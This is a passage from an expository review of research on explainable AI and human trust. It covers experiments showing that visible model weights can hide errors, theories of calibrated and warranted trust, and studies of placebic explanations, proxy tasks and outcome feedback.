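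On apartment 12, people who saw the weights were worse at spotting the model's error than people who did not, contrary to the researchers' intuition. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and those who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated figure. The results for apartment 11 were less clear. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but those who saw the weights made larger errors about the price. People with no model did best on that apartment.

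A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people. The results were much the same. People who saw two weights were off by $12,000 when guessing the model's prediction, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups, but they followed the model no more closely than those groups did. As in the first experiment, people who saw weights departed less from the model's prediction for apartment 12.

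### Why visible weights hid the error

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a different measure of how much the model influenced them. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned about the model, and then revised each estimate after seeing its prediction. Their weight of advice is the size of the revision divided by the distance between their first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and moves to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box "Human Expert" instead of "Model" made no significant difference either.

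This time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the price of the odd apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. First, participants had already looked at each apartment on its own, so they could notice the bathrooms before a screen full of numbers distracted them. Second, the earlier experiments may have caused anchoring, in which a number that a person has just seen or given pulls their next estimate towards it. In those experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could predict the model well had guessed a high number for apartment 12, which may have drawn their own estimate upwards.

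The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two. The researchers removed the step of guessing the model's prediction, and with it that anchor. They used only the two-feature model, and half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. A second invented apartment squeezed three bathrooms into 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

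| What participants saw | 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible weights, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden weights, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible weights, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden weights, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's figure, so anchoring on their own guess cannot fully explain this. With the message, the remaining differences between people who saw the weights and those who didn't were not significant, as we would expect if the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

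However, the evidence for information overload is indirect, because the researchers did not track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud. The weights may instead have given people a reason to accept the high price, since they could see that each bathroom was "worth" $350,000, while the message gave them a reason to doubt it. Either explanation would support warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and showing the weights only on request. The paper offers some of these as ideas for further testing.

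### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A participant who knows the model can predict its output, but to catch its mistake they have to compare that output with outside knowledge, in this case of what a third bathroom adds to the value of a tiny apartment. A person could apply the formula perfectly, arrive at $1,516,000 and see nothing wrong. A doctor could likewise memorise the pneumonia rules and predict every output, including the low risk the rules assign to patients with asthma. Simulatability is therefore a poor measure of whether someone can supervise a model, although it is often the easiest to test.

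Reading the model exposed the fault in the pneumonia case but helped to hide it in the apartment study, because the people reading it had different tasks. The pneumonia researchers were examining the model itself and had time to ask why each rule was there, while the participants in the apartment study were pricing one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were also examining the model when they designed the odd apartments. They noticed that the weight for bathrooms was unreasonably large and could tell from it where the model would fail. Their participants could see the same weight, but it did not alert them to the problem.

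People also applied what they learned from visible weights to new cases. In a small pilot for the third experiment, participants gave a first estimate for each apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, apparently because they had learned the formula and begun to use it themselves. This better understanding of the model should improve their estimates for ordinary apartments, but it would lead them to repeat the model's error on an apartment with three tiny bathrooms.

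### Data scientists who misread their tools

If visible models mainly help people who look for faults, data scientists should benefit most. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They planted common problems in US census data on who earns more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38, and the charts showed this.

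Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each used one of two tools to explore the data and a model. One tool displayed the curves of a GAM, and the other applied SHAP to a more complex model. The researchers asked about six issues and counted an issue as found if a participant showed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted to test further. Participants found 2.5 on average. Four of the eleven questioned the jump at age 38, and only one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under several names. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the effect of being 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

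A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience produced similar results on a larger scale. When asked what the score axis on the charts meant, 5.6% described it accurately for explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% for charts of the whole model. About half did not understand the charts at all. For some participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants were less confident in the model, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for use.

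Some participants did use the tools as intended. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. The GAM charts also led to more correct answers than the SHAP charts and took less mental effort. But survey participants could not explore the data themselves as they would at work, and had to rely on the results of commands others had run.

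### How far the findings reach

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only laypeople, a linear model and one kind of task. An estate agent might immediately notice three bathrooms in 726 square feet without a red message, and visible weights could then do no harm. Details of the models may also have mattered. The eight-feature version lowered its price estimate for each additional room, to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have taken this for an error. People with the two-feature version had six facts that the model didn't use, and may have thought it too crude to follow. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after the example of a model that predicts well whether people will go to the cinema but doesn't take into account that one of them has just broken a leg.

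These objections cast more doubt on the numbers than on the distinction between predicting a model and catching its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues' participants were experts, and most of them also missed visible faults. But the study did not compare people with and without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations made participants worse at finding faults, as the weights did for apartment 12.

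In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied how expertise changes the use of explanations by watching 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists analyse Titanic passenger data with SHAP. The participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model and its explanations. The novices got 81% right and the experts 74%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The two groups were about equally confident.

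Novices went through all the SHAP charts and let them guide the analysis, while experts started from their own hypotheses and consulted the charts selectively. The novices' approach helped them remember the content but put them at risk of relying on it too much. Close reading of the charts helped in answering the questions, so the novices' higher score is weak evidence about which group would have noticed a planted fault like the jump at age 38.

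## Trust and trustworthiness

A loan officer who understands a lending model still has to judge how far to depend on it. The second premise of the common argument is that this understanding will bring the officer's trust into line with what the model can do. Testing this premise requires a definition of trust, and researchers have treated trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour.

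### Trust between people

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting person expects the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, as when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee who might mishandle it.

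This definition excludes several things that resemble trust. People may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any foul play, which removes most of the risk. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts that boss with bad news. Confidence differs from trust because it involves no awareness of risk. Mayer and colleagues borrow an example from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, of someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon and never considers the alternative. That person is confident, whereas a person who trusts sees that things could go wrong and goes ahead anyway. (In experiments on AI advice, "confidence" often means something else, namely how sure participants are of their own answers.)

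Being willing to take a risk is also different from taking it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people act on their trust when it exceeds the risk they perceive. A loan officer might accept a model's advice on a $1,000 loan but recheck it on a $500,000 loan, while trusting the model equally in both cases.

### Trust in automation

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) extended the idea to machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they treat reliance as behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there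 is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

They class the 1995 definition as an intention, because it speaks of willingness. Both definitions contain the same two elements, accepted vulnerability and an expectation about what the other party will do, and both keep trust apart from the act of relying. Trustworthiness is different again, because it belongs to the person or system that someone trusts. Mayer and colleagues trace it to three characteristics in people, and Lee and See match these to three kinds of information about a machine:

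| In a person | In a machine | What a loan officer might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability: skill in the relevant area | Performance: what it does, and how reliably | How often is the model right about applicants like this one? |
| Integrity: keeping to acceptable principles | Process: how it works, and whether that suits the situation | Does it decide on grounds that a lender should use? |
| Benevolence: wanting to do the other person good | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Did the developers build it for home loans or for credit cards? |

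A list of feature contributions concerns only the second row. It gives the officer no direct information about the model's error rate or what the developers designed the model for.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways people use automation badly. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a machine properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Lee and See give examples of both. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits they could have brought.

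According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse of automation, often because designers overlook how rare the problem is. Suppose one in every 1,000 checks has a fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 5% of the checks without one. In 10,000 checks, it will sound about 510 times, about 500 of them false. Operators who ignore it are right that any given alarm is probably false, but they will miss the ten real faults.

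Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fit a machine's abilities:

- **Calibration** is the match between the level of trust and what the machine can do. Too much trust encourages misuse and too little encourages disuse.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. It is poor if a model's accuracy ranges from 55% to 95% across types of loan and the officer trusts it almost equally on all of them.
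- **Specificity** is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. An officer with specific trust might rely on the model for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones, and become more cautious when interest rates jump.

Even accurate beliefs about a system's reliability may not change whether people follow its advice. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues also find that researchers still have no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

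### Trust in a stated contract

The most detailed attempt to define trust for explainable AI is *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021). Their account starts with vulnerability, which means a person must see that an unwanted outcome from using the model is possible but not certain. For a loan officer, that outcome might be a borrower who defaults; for an applicant, it might be a refusal or a higher interest rate than they deserve. If the officer already knows the right answer and does not depend on the model, trust is not involved.

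The next element is anticipation. People trust so that they can expect a certain behaviour despite the risk. This expectation is a belief, and it can be wrong. Someone may trust a model without being able to predict what it will do.

An account of trust in AI has to specify which behaviour the person expects. Jacovi and colleagues call this the contract, and argue that every claim about trust in AI should state one. The contract might be that a loan model predicts repayment correctly, treats applicants of different races equally, or keeps their data private. A loan officer can trust the model to do one of these things and distrust it on another. Mayer and colleagues similarly noted that, when asked about people, "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?"

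A contract also depends on context. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusted his word processor with simple documents but was sure it would crash on long ones. They advise developers to state which contracts a model can keep, because users may otherwise assume one the developers never intended.

In this account, distrust is the belief that the model may not fulfil the contract, together with a refusal to be vulnerable to the model, which makes it more than a lack of trust. Distrust is useful when it is correct, because an officer who knows where a model fails can still use it elsewhere.

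### How a model with 50% accuracy can be useful

Jacovi and colleagues challenge the idea that trusting a model to be correct means believing it has high accuracy, though that seems to be what people mean. They describe a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern, the user can anticipate when the model will be right, although its accuracy has not changed.

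Suppose a lending model assesses 100 salaried and 100 self-employed applicants. It is right about 80 of the salaried applicants and 20 of the self-employed ones, or 100 of 200 overall. An officer working alone would be right about 65 in each group, or 130 in total. If the officer learns how the model's accuracy differs between the groups, follows the model for salaried applicants and ignores it for the others, they get 80 + 65 = 145 right together. This is complementary performance, because the total is higher than either would achieve alone, even though the model looked worthless on average. The officer could get 160 right by reversing the model's advice on self-employed applicants.

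Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can access the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones. This is a demanding requirement for an explanation, because a list of feature contributions might show that employment status mattered to a decision without showing that the model is usually wrong about the self-employed. To learn that, someone has to compare the model's outputs with known outcomes for each group. The example supports reporting accuracy by group at least as strongly as explaining the model's reasoning.

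### Trust won by a polished interface

A model is trustworthy for a given contract if it can keep that contract. People can trust a model that is not trustworthy, or not trust one that is. Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Companies with large budgets can pay for both attractive interfaces and accurate models, so the two tend to occur together, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If someone secretly made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, this user would trust the model as much as before. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model performs well every time the user relies on it. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a clinical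 tool in which the interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, rearranging the feature names did not lower people's confidence that the explanations were reasonable. Their confidence therefore did not depend on the explanations being correct.

The causal definition leads to a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
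2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by damaging it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more users' trust in a model changes when researchers change its accuracy, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose users rate their trust in a 90% accurate model at 6 out of 7. If they still rate it at 6 after the researchers reduce its accuracy to 60%, their trust apparently came from something other than accuracy. If the rating falls to 3, accuracy was probably a large part of the cause.

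If users' trust stays the same after a model becomes worse, the result is hard to interpret. Users may not have noticed the decline, because that takes enough cases and some feedback on the outcomes. Lee and See also report studies in which some participants' trust changed a great deal with a machine's ability while others' hardly changed. A fair test would therefore give users a realistic chance to detect the change and compare them with a group whose model stayed the same.

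Warranted trust is defined by its cause and calibrated trust by its level, although Jacovi and colleagues treat them as much the same thing. If an officer expects a model to be 90% accurate because of its interface, and the model is in fact 90% accurate, the officer's trust is calibrated but unwarranted. Another officer might follow the model's monthly error reports and adjust to every change, but always expect the model to be ten percentage points more accurate than it is. That officer's trust is warranted but poorly calibrated. The difference matters when the model's accuracy changes, because only the second officer will notice.

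### Two sources of warranted trust

Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its results. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind intrinsic trust and compare it to trusting a doctor who supports a diagnosis with respectable studies. It requires the user to understand how the model actually reaches its outputs, and this process has to match what the user already believes about good reasoning for the task. For example, someone who thinks the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to its subject would want to know that a text classifier ignores commas.

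An explanation can be easy to follow without matching the reader's idea of good reasoning. A layperson may understand a small decision tree for a specialist medical task but not know which questions it should include, and so gains no intrinsic trust from reading it. The neurologists in the Assess MS project knew what good reasoning looked like, and the model's random blocks of video did not resemble it.

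Matching a user's expectations is evidence of trustworthiness only if those expectations are right. Jacovi and colleagues give this condition little attention, stating that a model becomes more trustworthy when its process matches the user's expectations. That does not follow from the definition of trustworthiness as the ability to keep a contract. For example, a lender who wrongly believes that people from a certain district never repay would find a model that penalises the district very convincing.

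Trust based on results is called extrinsic. A patient may trust a doctor in this way because the doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school known for strict examinations. For a model, the evidence may come from a test set, its performance in actual use, or an expert who has examined it on the user's behalf.

Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only if both the model and the evaluation are sound. A test on data is sound only if the data are correctly labelled and represent the cases the model will be used on, those cases do not change much over time, and the score measures the contract in question. The last condition is especially difficult to meet for a contract such as fairness, which has several mathematical definitions that no model can satisfy all at once.

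Credentials can also fail as a basis for trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) recall a fraudster who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her because they assumed somebody had checked her credentials.

### The argument that a track record is enough

If results can warrant trust on their own, people may not need to understand a model at all. The case for this view is strongest in medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades, though it is still uncertain why it works. Evidence that these drugs help patients justifies prescribing them.

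Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. This argument fitted what their colleagues expected of good reasoning, so it would have earned intrinsic trust, but clinical trials eventually showed it to be false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the participants who took the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate.

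Supporters of this view also compare models with doctors, whose judgements often rest on associations they cannot fully explain. If a black box is more accurate than a readable model, choosing the readable one means more errors. Among 1,000 patients with a disease, a readable model that detects 92% of cases would miss 30 more than a black box that detects 95%. Supporters therefore want careful testing instead of a general demand for explanations. They would limit each system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

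In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) address what Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity in computer simulations. In the definition Schmidt and Blatt quote, a process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning those that bear on whether its results are justified. No scientist can check every step of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek respond with computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust a result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not they can follow that process. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán applies computational reliabilism to algorithms more broadly.

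Reliability in this sense covers more than a test score. Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of indicator: the system's technical robustness, its fit with established scientific practice in computing, and how a scientific community comes to accept results. They also object to relying on explanations, because a program that explains a black box could itself be biased or mistaken, and checking it with another program raises the same problem. This objection applies to surrogates and other post-hoc methods, but it has little force against Rudin's three-rule model, which people can read without a second program.

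### When the test does not match the use

The main reply to the track-record argument is that a record covers only the conditions under which it was collected. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier scored well only because its test posts contained the same accidental clues as its training posts, so the first of the three assumptions failed.

In the pneumonia case, the third assumption failed. The model correctly predicted low risk for patients with asthma under the hospitals' usual treatment, but this did not mean they could safely go home. A supporter of track records can reasonably say that the fault lay in using the model for a task on which nobody had validated it. But somebody has to notice that the two tasks differ, as the researchers did by reading the rules. A trial of the model's admission decisions would also have revealed the problem, but only by withholding intensive care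 from patients who needed it.

People who knew how hospitals treat asthma could also have avoided this without reading the model, by asking what the data left out before training began. This requires understanding the data rather than the algorithm, so it is possible even when the model is a complete black box. But it helps only with problems that someone thinks to ask about, and readable rules can reveal others.

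A model can score highly without meeting the contract that matters. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from facial features with about 95% accuracy. They argue that a judge could not trust its outputs, because sentencing people for the shape of their mouths would violate their right to due process. A court's contract requires a verdict based on what the accused did. Greater accuracy on photographs would not meet that requirement, and understanding why requires some knowledge of which features the model uses.

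*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to take interpretability into account. A model can't help patients if doctors ignore it, however well it did in trials. This argument depends on how doctors behave, and it would no longer hold if they came to accept black boxes with good records, as they accepted aspirin.

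### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting models. Annette Baier distinguished trusting a person from relying on an object. The two differ in which reactions are appropriate when things go wrong. Someone whose friend reveals a secret can feel betrayed and ask for an apology, while someone whose car fails to start can only be disappointed. Reliance in this philosophical sense is an attitude of counting on something, whereas in experiments on AI advice it is observable behaviour.

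Durán and Pozzi explain that, on this view, trust is reliance plus an extra factor. Philosophers disagree about what that factor is. Karen Jones describes it as an expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Katherine Hawley describes it as a commitment that the other person has made and is expected to keep. An algorithm is not moved by anything and makes no commitments. Mark Ryan concluded in 2020 that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.

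Jacovi and colleagues answer that people do attribute intentions to AI systems and can feel betrayed by them, so "reliance" does not fully describe the attitude. This shows that the attitude exists, but not that it is fitting, since people also get angry at cars. Their idea of a contract, which they take partly from Hawley, gives a better answer. The developer, who can make commitments, has an obligation to deliver a model that does what users have been led to expect, and the model is either able or unable to do it. Lee and See had similarly argued that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers.

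Durán and Pozzi describe several other ways to keep using the word "trust" for AI. One treats trust as relying on an AI system without monitoring it, with no moral element. Another holds that people give the system authority to decide within certain limits, and that its designers have to answer for how it decides. A third holds that when people say they trust an AI system, they really trust the people who made it.

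An experiment that Lee and See describe suggests that attitudes towards people and machines differ. Participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The same automatic controller always took over, but some participants believed it was another operator. Participants who thought others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed person, but not to the machine. Trust in the partner predicted delegation to the machine more strongly than delegation to the supposed person.

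The common argument about explanations requires only that people have an attitude towards a model that involves accepting a risk, and that this attitude affects whether they take its advice. Both can be true even if Baier is right about the word "trust". Her distinction matters more when a model fails. An applicant who loses a home because of a wrong refusal has a claim against the lender that chose the model and the developers who said what it could do. Saying that the model "broke their trust" can draw attention away from the lender and developers.

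## Why trust is a harder target than task performance

According to the second premise of the common argument, a loan officer who understands a lending model will trust it about as much as it deserves. A company that wanted this result could treat trust as a target by picking a measure of it, changing the explanations and checking whether the measure improved. Developers raise the accuracy of models in much the same way, but with trust it is often unclear what would count as an improvement.

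### More accuracy is better, more trust may not be

Other things being equal, a lending model that gets 74% of held-back cases right is better than one that gets 72%, and a developer can compare the two models without knowing who will use them.

Trust is a relation between a particular person and a system, so one officer may trust a model too much while a colleague trusts it too little. The best level of trust is rarely the highest. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and officers rate their trust from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are certain it is right. An explanation that raises one officer's trust from 0.5 to 0.7 helps, but one that raises a colleague's by the same amount, from 0.7 to 0.9, does harm.

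It is also uncertain whether understanding comes before trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) observes that research on explanations generally assumes people trust what they understand, and argues that people may also need trust because explaining is difficult. An officer who could check every step of a decision would have little need to trust it. Better understanding might then reduce the need for trust rather than bring trust to the right level.

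### Three users with the same average trust

Suppose a model advises on ten cases and is right on seven. Three users rate their trust in each piece of advice:

| User | Rating on the 7 right cases | Rating on the 3 wrong cases | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Cleo | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

All three averages equal the model's accuracy, so all three users would appear perfectly calibrated in a study that compared only averages. But if each user follows only the advice they rate above 0.6, Ana follows all ten recommendations, including the three wrong ones. Ben follows the seven right ones and rejects the rest. Cleo does the reverse and gets every case wrong if there are only two possible answers. In Lee and See's terms, the users differ in resolution, which an average cannot measure.

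Asking about each case separately is therefore better, but it doesn't show what the right rating would have been. The developer can check a prediction once the borrower has repaid or defaulted, but there is no similar way to check how much Ana should have trusted it. If nothing on her screen distinguished the good advice from the bad, 0.7 was the right rating for every case, including the three where the model failed. If Ben's screen contained a clue to which advice was good, 0.7 would have been too low for some cases and too high for others. The right level of trust depends on what each person could have known, which no dataset records.

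### Empty reasons and disappointing grades

People's trust can also depend on things unrelated to how good a system is. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier to copy five pages. 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 93% when the researcher said they had to make copies, which explained nothing, and 94% when the researcher gave a real reason, being in a rush.

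In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten read that the algorithm uses these details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and were shown its level of certainty.

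When participants were asked whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, their median answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty explanations and 5 with real ones. On the other four statements about trust, the median was the same for empty and real explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups.

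Eiband and colleagues had only ten people per group, so they could describe the results but not test them for significance. One of the empty explanations also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise may have persuaded them more than the empty reason did.

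Other experiments found different effects. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations never raised people's stated trust, and lowered it for a classifier with 97% accuracy. People distrusted a classifier with 3% accuracy whatever explanation came with it.

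Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. They misjudged a system they had just watched at work, though their distrust could be defended because a model with strange explanations may well fail on new images.

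The effect of an explanation can also depend on whether people like the result. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, ran a field experiment in an online course where learners graded each other's essays and an algorithm corrected the grades for harsh or careless graders. It assigned 103 learners at random to one of three versions of the page that announced their grade. The averages on a trust scale from 0 to 6 were:

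| What the page told the learner | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusts it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades from each peer | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The same system graded all the learners, so it was equally trustworthy for all of them. Learners with disappointing grades trusted it less than satisfied learners did, unless they read how the adjustment worked. When they also saw their peers' original grades, the gap returned. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people, or drew their attention from the fair procedure back to the unwelcome result. The gap closed with the explanation alone partly because satisfied learners' trust was also lower in that condition, though with so few learners this may be chance.

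A course provider that wanted to maximise trust among disappointed learners would choose the middle version, which leaves out the figures a learner would need to check the adjustment.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports a similar drop in trust for programs that choose actions based on beliefs and goals. Full explanations of an action lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. Explanations of why the program chose one action over another led to higher trust than full explanations. The system was trustworthy, so the full explanations moved trust in the wrong direction.

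### What people say and what they do

All these studies measured trust at least partly with questionnaires, which ask people how far they agree with statements about a system and usually average the answers. The questions differ a good deal between studies. Kizilcec averaged learners' answers to four questions about how fair the grading was, how accurate it was, whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly, and how well they understood the calculation. A learner who understands the system better therefore gets a higher trust score even if nothing else changes, so the score is a poor test of whether understanding leads to trust.

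Psychologists check a questionnaire's reliability by testing whether people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. High reliability means the statements measure something in common. It doesn't show whether a person's trust is too high or too low for the system.

Stated trust also may not predict how well people decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a realistic task with a proxy task, an artificial substitute that is easier to run. In both, people looked at 24 pictures of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four similar meals with known fat content or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

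In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. In the realistic task, other people gave their own answers after seeing the AI's recommendation. The results were:

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with the AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation people trusted and preferred | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
| Explanation that helped them notice the AI's errors | Not part of the task | Similar meals |

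A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have wrongly expected users to trust the similar meals more. Running the realistic task but looking only at trust would have favoured the list of ingredients, even though users who saw it missed more of the AI's errors. The similar meals could reveal such errors, as when they showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

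Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study an AI's explanations to predict its output, but can ignore them when making a decision. Guessing the model's prediction in the apartment-price experiments was also a proxy task, which is another reason not to take high simulatability as a sign that people will use a model well.

Trust does sometimes increase with accuracy. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs and an AI's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% lower than the applicant's true suitability. Participants trusted the system more when the scores were accurate, apparently because the wrong scores clashed with what they expected.

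The second premise predicts this, but explanations did not produce it. Participants could compare each score with a CV and form their own opinion. The half who also saw explanations of the scores stayed closer to the wrong scores than the others did. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the explanations to make the errors more obvious, but they conclude that explanations can instead convince people that an output is good.

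### Little to lose, and little time

Trust involves accepting a risk, but most experiments put very little at stake. Eiband and colleagues' participants chose lunch for a fictional mother. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $2 per session, and the proxy-task session lasted about seven minutes. Kizilcec's study is an exception because the learners' certificates depended on their grades.

A person's trust in a model may depend on what is at stake, whereas the model's accuracy on a given set of photographs does not. Someone who readily accepts a model's diagnosis of a stranger's mole from a photograph might want a second opinion about their own. Researchers can pay participants for correct answers to encourage effort, but losing a bonus of a few dollars is a small risk compared with losing a home or missing a cancer.

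Short experiments also give trust little time to develop. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) tracked how people responded to a model from one case to the next. Across two experiments, 1,511 participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then revised each estimate after seeing the prediction of a model with 79% accuracy. Some also saw an explanation of either the model in general or the individual prediction. Some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

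Ahn and colleagues measured the weight of advice, as the third apartment-price experiment did. They call it behavioural trust, although it measures reliance. Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both of their experiments. Explanations had a smaller effect, which disappeared in some analyses.

Participants who learned the outcomes followed the model more, but their predictions improved only slightly, and the improvement was significant in only one of the experiments. This was partly because they reacted more extremely. For example, someone might first predict 40%, see the model predict 60%, and then answer 75%. Participants went beyond the advice like this in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without. They moved away from the advice in 7% of cases with feedback and 3% without. Going a little beyond the model's figure still helped on average,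 but moving away from it made predictions worse.

People who did worse because they had followed the model relied on it less immediately afterwards. One failure is weak evidence against a model that is right 79% of the time, since it will be wrong in about two cases out of ten. People's reliance rose after good experiences and fell after bad ones, even though the model's accuracy stayed the same. A questionnaire at the end of such a session would partly measure how the last few cases went.

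### Fifteen skin lesions

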